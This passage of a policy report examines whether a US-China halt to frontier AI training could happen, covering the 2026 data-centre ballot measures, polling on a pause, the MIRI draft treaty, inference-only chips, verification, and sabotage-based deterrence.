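Three days before that meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts expect the new rules and the changed politics in Washington to test relations between the two countries. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

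Competition is the documented obstacle to a stronger agreement. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. America is ahead, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that American developers must keep their lead. He also said that competition would not affect the military agreement, so he evidently thinks rivals can accept limits on how they use AI while refusing limits on how capable it becomes. But the two governments have not publicly tried to negotiate a halt, so nobody knows what either would demand in return for one.

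### The elections of November 2026

On 3 November, the day Democrats won both chambers of Congress, voters in ten states decided local measures on data centres. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) has the most complete count. It lists 41 measures and reports that voters favoured new limits in 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of under a thousand people, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects.

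Other counts differ. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reported 45 measures the morning after the vote, before some places had reported results. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cited a consultancy's count of 44 successful restrictions in November. The election website Ballotpedia found 46 wins for limits out of 47 decided measures, but it counted all of 2026 (Chen, *Election results 2026*, 2026). The trackers define data-centre measures differently, but each lists Harwood as the only defeat.

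Some headlines exaggerated what voters had done. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reported bans in at least six places. Many of the other measures were much narrower. Several apply only to data centres above 25 megawatts or last only 180 days, and others require a public vote before officials approve a project. A 25-megawatt cap would still keep out a frontier training site, which may need hundreds of megawatts, but the developer could look for land in another county.

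Most voters' stated reasons had little to do with superintelligence. Jamil Davis, an organiser in northern Florida, said people on their doorsteps almost always brought up utility bills and data centres, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Tom's Hardware gives electricity costs and noise as the main concerns, and National Law Review adds water and the loss of farmland. A developer that paid for its own power station and built far from houses could satisfy many of these voters and still train any model it wanted.

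The results count against the idea that a rich industry always wins. Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, says that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. The group is a party to the dispute and the true ratio may be much lower, but the industry still lost badly. Mother Jones' *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) cited research finding that local opposition had already blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects between March and June 2025, although most of the 17 projects behind that figure were only delayed or may have moved elsewhere.

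The electorates were also small. In *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, Slade, Stockton and colleagues counted 265,967 votes on the measures, 77% of them for restrictions. More than 100 million Americans have voted in recent midterms, so roughly one voter in 400 voted on these measures. The places that hold such votes also tend to be ones where a project has already angered people.

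Owners of existing data centres may profit from the restrictions, as some companies might from a shared halt in training. State laws often protect projects that already have approval, and National Law Review predicts that the owners of these projects will face less new competition and perhaps charge higher rents.

The congressional results matter more for national law. Slade and colleagues, writing for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, found that at least 47 winning candidates, about 9% of Congress, had supported a federal moratorium on data centres. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott had paused new data-centre connections to the power grid during an energy audit, but he lost to Gina Hinojosa, who promises an immediate statewide moratorium. Texas has more than 400 data centres, so it could soon become a much bigger test of whether a government can stop an AI building boom, though Hinojosa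 may need the legislature's help to impose the moratorium.

### What people told pollsters

The wording of a question changes how many people say they support a halt. In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults about a pause on AI research and found 51% in favour and 25% against. Around the same time, YouGov asked about a six-month pause and found 58–61% in favour. The margin of error for a random sample of 2,444 is about two percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, and Rethink Priorities thought its more neutral wording explained the difference.

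The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It reported that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. The total combines both answers, though only people who gave the first might accept continued training as long as companies kept testing. The institute was campaigning for a prohibition when it published the result.

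An AP-NORC poll of September 2026 also found 64%, but this was the share who said AI was developing "too fast". People who hold that view may want development slowed, but not necessarily stopped. AP's report does not give the sample size or the full question.

Polls on data centres show similar or higher numbers. A Heatmap survey in August found that 75% of the public opposed data centres in their communities, and Pew Research Center found that six in ten would not be comfortable with a new one in their area. Both polls asked about local data centres, and people can oppose those without wanting less AI. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, but the question combined the two, so the result does not distinguish fear of superintelligence from anger about electricity prices.

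People can support a pause in a poll without giving anything up. If Congress considered a bill, they would have to weigh a halt against their pensions, their jobs and what China might do, and opponents would spend heavily to emphasize those concerns. Supporters of a pause may also disagree about its length, its threshold and what should end it, and Congress would have to choose one version. The bill would then need to get past the Senate's 60-vote rule and any presidential veto.

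A new group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign this week to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, says a halt would give Congress time to write good laws. The freeze campaign wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. Most states that voted on a freeze in 1982 supported it, and the House passed a resolution in favour in 1983, but the Senate did not, and no freeze took effect. In 1987 Ronald Reagan, who had opposed the freeze, signed a treaty to eliminate a class of missiles. The freeze campaign may have helped make that treaty possible, which suggests that a movement can influence policy without winning the law it asks for.

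### Has any government tried and failed?

No national government has ordered its frontier AI developers to stop training, so pressure from investors, generals or foreign rivals has never forced a government to abandon such an order.

The closest national case was in Italy and involved a product already in use. On 31 March 2023, nine days after the open letter, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes the authority had asked for. A single regulator had made OpenAI comply, even though Italy had no leading AI developer. But the order concerned privacy and did not restrict training, and Italy was a small part of OpenAI's market. The local votes on data centres also show that public decisions can constrain AI companies. Their effect is similarly limited,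 because a town that keeps out a data centre cannot prevent superintelligence from being built elsewhere.

The veto of California's SB 1047 is reasonable evidence that companies can defeat a safety law, but the bill would have let training continue. Sanders and his allies have tried to pass an actual pause but have not yet persuaded enough colleagues to hold a vote. This shows a lack of support in Congress, but the available evidence does not establish how much of it is due to lobbying, fear of China or ordinary doubt about the danger.

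Defenders of the impossibility claim can reasonably reply that if incentives stop governments from wanting a halt, we should expect three and a half years to pass without any attempt, even a failed one. McGuire's account of the talks with China supports this, as does the way Trump keeps returning to the subject of the race.

But the events of these three and a half years are also what one would expect if most leaders do not think the danger is serious enough to justify a halt. A disaster or better evidence could quickly change the minds of unconvinced leaders, whereas leaders who are convinced but trapped by rivals would need the rivals to change what they do. Trump went from "hoax" to "I don't mind guardrails" in about two months, with an election in between and no concession from China. The change in wording is small and he may not act on it, but it suggests that at least part of the resistance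 depends on domestic opinion.

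## Agreements meant to make stopping the better choice

A government that wants a halt but fears its rivals needs them to change their behavior, and an agreement might achieve that. The gain from racing depends on whether a cheater would get caught, what would happen to it then, and how well it could do without cheating, all of which governments can change.

### Four ways to change the choice

Detection makes a secret training run less likely to finish, and penalties make getting caught worse. Assurance that rivals have stopped removes the fear of being the only one to stop, and continued income from existing models makes the agreement easier to keep.

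Suppose a government values a successful secret run at 100, getting caught at −50, and keeping the agreement at 20. If the chance of getting caught is d, the expected value of cheating is 100 × (1 − d) − 50 × d, or 100 − 150d. The government does better to keep the agreement if d is above about 53%. The table changes one of these numbers at a time.

| Change | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
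| None | 53% |
| The penalty rises from 50 to 100 | 40% |
| Income from existing models raises the value of keeping the agreement from 20 to 40 | 40% |
| There is a one-in-ten chance that the rival is cheating, which would leave the government with −80 instead of 20 | 60% |
| A successful secret run is worth 1,000 | 93% |

In this example, extra income helps as much as doubling the penalty. Distrust makes cheating more attractive even to a government that would rather not cheat, so inspectors are useful even when they find nothing. The last row is closer to what Aschenbrenner expects. If superintelligence would let its owner dominate everyone else, inspectors have to catch almost all cheating.

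Governments also have to detect cheating early enough to respond. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb, which would give other governments time to act on a breach. The forum post *AI breakout time* proposes designing an AI pause the same way. It suggests either freezing each company at its current level or letting the others catch up with the leader. The second option would give China more reason to sign, but the United States would lose its lead.

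### The MIRI agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing models. Each of the treaty's five main parts deals with a different temptation to cheat.

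First, the treaty would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders bill, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Under a common limit, no company has to build a bigger model just because a law-abiding competitor is building one. But the limit alone doesn't stop anyone from training in secret.

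The treaty would therefore move chips into monitored sites. Outside those sites, nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025. At the rate used earlier, 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and about five years to reach the upper one. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips, so a company could not easily switch them from serving customers to training.

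Coalition governments would look for undeclared chips using sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues reject a voluntary count because each side would assume that the other was hiding chips.

Tracking new chips from the factory addresses the temptation to stockpile them secretly, but recent experience with export controls is discouraging. Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* reported that a study by the research group Unemployment Labs found four Chinese companies had apparently trained six models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to export to China. The researchers looked for traces of the random numbers that a model starts with, which differ by chip. Their method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. They estimated that two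 of the Chinese models had each needed thousands of Blackwell chips for two to three months.

The study shows which chips the companies used, but not whether they smuggled those chips or used them abroad. It also gives inspectors a new way to catch violations, but the method requires access to the model's weights (its internal numbers) and works only after training.

The fourth part restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. Without it, developers could use better methods to get around the limit on training. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. But researchers can have ideas without using monitored chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that inspectors check the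 code of permitted training runs for new methods, but acknowledges that this would miss work in secret data centres. A capable model could also do forbidden research. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to monitor nearly all chips to detect this.

Enforcement is the last part. States that joined could receive security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while those that refused could face export controls and sanctions. If these measures failed, the coalition could disrupt a project by other means. Such threats might well deter a small country, but they are much less credible between the United States and China, because an attack by either could lead to nuclear war. If one of them cheated, the main penalty would be that the other also resumed training, which would not worry a cheater that was already far ahead.

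Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up America's lead, might leak secrets through inspections and would impose costs on financial markets. They also say that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

### Chips that can run models but not train them

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. The statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, who co-wrote the paper, explained the idea in an interview with Nautilus. They also wrote about it with the economist Barry Eichengreen in *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, published in Mint.

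Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. The new chips would restrict certain operations required for training, making it impractical to train a new frontier model even with many of them. Some could have a single approved model built into their circuits. Governments would register and monitor the older chips, then phase them out as replacements arrived. Scientists might still use some training chips at internationally governed sites, for research they had declared.

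A hardwired pause would give other governments more warning than the MIRI agreement. The agreement, proposed by Scher and colleagues, would leave existing chips in place, so a state that expelled the inspectors could start training at once. After a hardwired pause had replaced the old chips, that state would first have to make new ones. It would need lithography machines from ASML, which depends on the German company Zeiss for its mirrors.

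According to the paper, the economy could cope with a pause because most of the present benefits of AI come from running models, which developers could still sell and customers could still use. Companies now have little reason to buy a chip built for one model, because a better model appears every few months. During a pause, the model would not be superseded. Replacing the old chips would also bring orders to chip makers, who would otherwise be among the first to suffer.

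Joel Brookhart, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, gave a similar estimate in the L.A. Times article *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). He expected a pause to slow growth only slightly. Investors, who had been counting on that growth, seemed more worried. That same day, talk of a slowdown sent Nvidia's shares down 3%, AMD's 4% and Intel's 6%. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday warn that existing developers could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulate them. Such a monopoly would be bad for customers, though it might make the developers less hostile to a pause.

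The chips are not ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated their feasibility as medium and estimated that they would take one to four years. It warned that people could probably use some existing inference chips, such as Amazon's Inferentia, for training without much effort. Until suitable chips were available, governments would have to rely on monitoring existing ones.

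Fithian thinks the size of a frontier training run makes this manageable. He says OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, and that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. Businesses also have a reason to report their chips to the tax authorities, because they can deduct the cost. A government hiding its own chips would not care about the deduction, but it would still have to disguise a very large site.

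A ten-year pause is less plausible if training methods keep improving. Even at the slower rate given earlier, a threefold efficiency gain each year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only two after ten years. If a pause slowed the gain to 1.5-fold a year, the run would still need only about 1,700. A model well beyond Astra would take more chips, but that number would fall too. The authors accept that the length of the pause depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

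### Could inspectors keep up?

Better methods would weaken the MIRI limits too. If the threefold trend continued for three years, 16 H100s could do in under ten weeks what takes them five years today. A sudden advance could be worse, because inspectors might have no warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed about sevenfold.

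Developers can also get more from a finished model by using more computing power each time they run it, for example by letting it reason for longer or having it produce many answers and choose the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that this can bring models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations up to frontier ability on some tasks. A law that counted only the computing used in training would not account for this improvement. *Is a pause enforceable?* suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a size below which a training run is too small to police.

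*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a game-theory model to estimate how long two countries would have reason to cooperate. It considers *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the AI Futures Project advocates a temporary pause by the United States and China, according to Semafor. The two countries would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI matched top human experts, and resume in 2040. In the model's main example, voluntary cooperation lasts 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, but if the cost doubles, cooperation never starts.

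Even the better result is little more than half of the planned five years. The numbers come from one set of assumptions, so they are not a forecast for any real agreement, but they show how much could depend on finding a cheap way to monitor.

One relatively simple method is to put inspectors inside the companies. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes giving American and Chinese inspectors broad physical access to frontier developers and read-only access to their messages and work logs. This would not require years of research into new monitoring technology.

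Either government might refuse inspections. A Chinese inspector who could read OpenAI's messages would probably learn things that would help Chinese companies if the agreement collapsed. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites in 1987. But that treaty was eliminating the missiles, so their secrets were losing value, whereas a better training method would still be useful after a pause. If a government refused during the negotiations, there would probably be no agreement. If it refused later, the other side would have to decide quickly whether it was cheating or only protecting secrets.

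### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of restraint that does not depend on mutual consent. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would have reason to stop it, because it might either dominate them or lose control of the system and endanger everyone.

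The rivals could begin with spying, then use hackers to spoil a training run, and finally attack power stations or the data centres themselves. A state that expected this would have little reason to make the attempt. "Superintelligence Strategy" calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and says it already exists to some extent. To make it safer, the paper suggests that governments explain in advance what they would do at each stage, build large data centres away from cities and consider inspections.

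The threat applies to a bid for dominance and would still allow much ordinary AI development. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want the United States to stay competitive and to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

The proposal relies heavily on penalties and gives governments little assurance. Nuclear deterrence works partly because a missile launch is easy to recognise, but it is hard to tell when work on a better coding assistant becomes a bid for dominance. A government might attack too late or attack a harmless project. Sabotage might also delay a project by only a few months, after which its owner could resume somewhere better protected.

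The MIRI agreement carries a similar danger of war if a powerful state refuses to comply. An agreement would at least let governments decide beforehand what counts as a violation and try sanctions first. Governments that take the threat of sabotage seriously also have a selfish reason to negotiate, because an agreed limit would be safer than waiting for an attack.

### The costs and dangers of restraint

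In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but was writing only for himself, is sympathetic to restraint but worries about how it might go wrong. He thinks there is a strong case for "building the brakes", giving governments at least the option to stop if they find stronger evidence of danger. He argues that if humanity could survive some situations only by slowing down, a person who rules out slowing down is in effect planning to die in those situations.

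He is more optimistic about domestic regulation than about international agreements, though not very optimistic about either. An international agreement might concentrate power, put AI development in fewer hands, let authoritarian governments gain ground, or provoke a political backlash without making anyone safer. A pause might also create an overhang, a stock of unused improvements that reaches society all at once when the pause ends. The chip proposal would reduce one source of overhang, because factories would stop adding to the supply of training chips.

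Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts progress, from "green-lighting", which approves the next step once it is safe enough. An agreement that only halts progress is easier to design. But if the halt could not last, governments would soon have to decide what to allow next, and the officials making that decision might need to see the companies' algorithms. Participating countries could find it very hard to accept such access, and the officials would gain a great deal of power.

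Some opponents fear that a body strong enough to enforce a worldwide halt could become a permanent tyranny. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. Their reply is persuasive only if someone is likely to build such a system fairly soon. A person who doubts this would see new powers to track chips and question researchers that prevent little danger. Limits on those powers would help, but a government determined to abuse them could ignore the limits.

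### Whether the reply is circular

The companies and investors who oppose a halt would also oppose a treaty requiring one. If they can block a law, they may be able to block the treaty, so the reply seems to depend on political will that was already missing.

Most people who propose these agreements admit that the agreements depend on political will. Holliday told Nautilus that political will was possibly the hardest part. He and his colleagues study only the case in which the United States and China both want to pause as long as each can be confident that the other has paused too. They therefore examine whether two willing governments could keep an agreement, not whether the governments will become willing.

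But many of those who refuse to stop alone would have reason to support an agreement. A shopkeeper may open on Sundays because her competitors do, yet vote for a law that closes every shop. A government in a trust game and a company that wants the whole industry to slow down are in a similar position. In these cases the reply is not circular, because the agreement provides the assurance they lacked that others will stop too.

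The objection is much stronger for people who would lose from a joint halt. An investor who paid for ten years of growth would still lose money, and an executive who wants to build superintelligence first would still have to give up that ambition. *Who Can Say No?* argues that investors have bet so much on speed that they will not let companies slow down. That overstates their power over Anthropic, whose founders control most of the votes, but investors could lobby against a treaty. Better verification would not remove this opposition, so the treaty's supporters would have to compensate these opponents or defeat them politically.

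Some early steps could win support from people who do not want a halt. Politicians who want to keep advanced chips from China have good reason to support tracking them, especially after the study of Blackwell chips. Such a register would also help the government find American chips during a later halt, but it would not reassure Beijing, which would want its own inspectors. The staged version of the MIRI agreement also starts with easier steps, including transparency and other measures to build confidence.

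The United States could also begin alone. Lifland and colleagues suggest that a temporary pause could require companies to use all their computing power for inference, a fairly simple rule to enforce. ChinaTalk argues that America could regulate without an agreement and probably keep its lead. For example, if American companies held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese developers would be missing roughly six months' worth of models to learn from.

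*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also envisions a short pause while governments prepare for a longer one, but says this pause would have to include China from the start if the American lead were small. A lead of six or seven months leaves little time to negotiate a treaty, let alone redesign the world's AI chips.

A disaster could also change what politicians are willing to do. Holliday thinks that if AI-enabled cyberattacks crippled critical infrastructure, policymakers might rapidly change their minds about which options were reasonable. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) likewise begins its scenario for a joint slowdown with a warning shot, an incident that alarms governments but leaves them able to respond. Their response would depend partly on what they blamed. Governments that thought the technology itself was out of control might negotiate,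 but a government that blamed its rival might decide to train AI faster.
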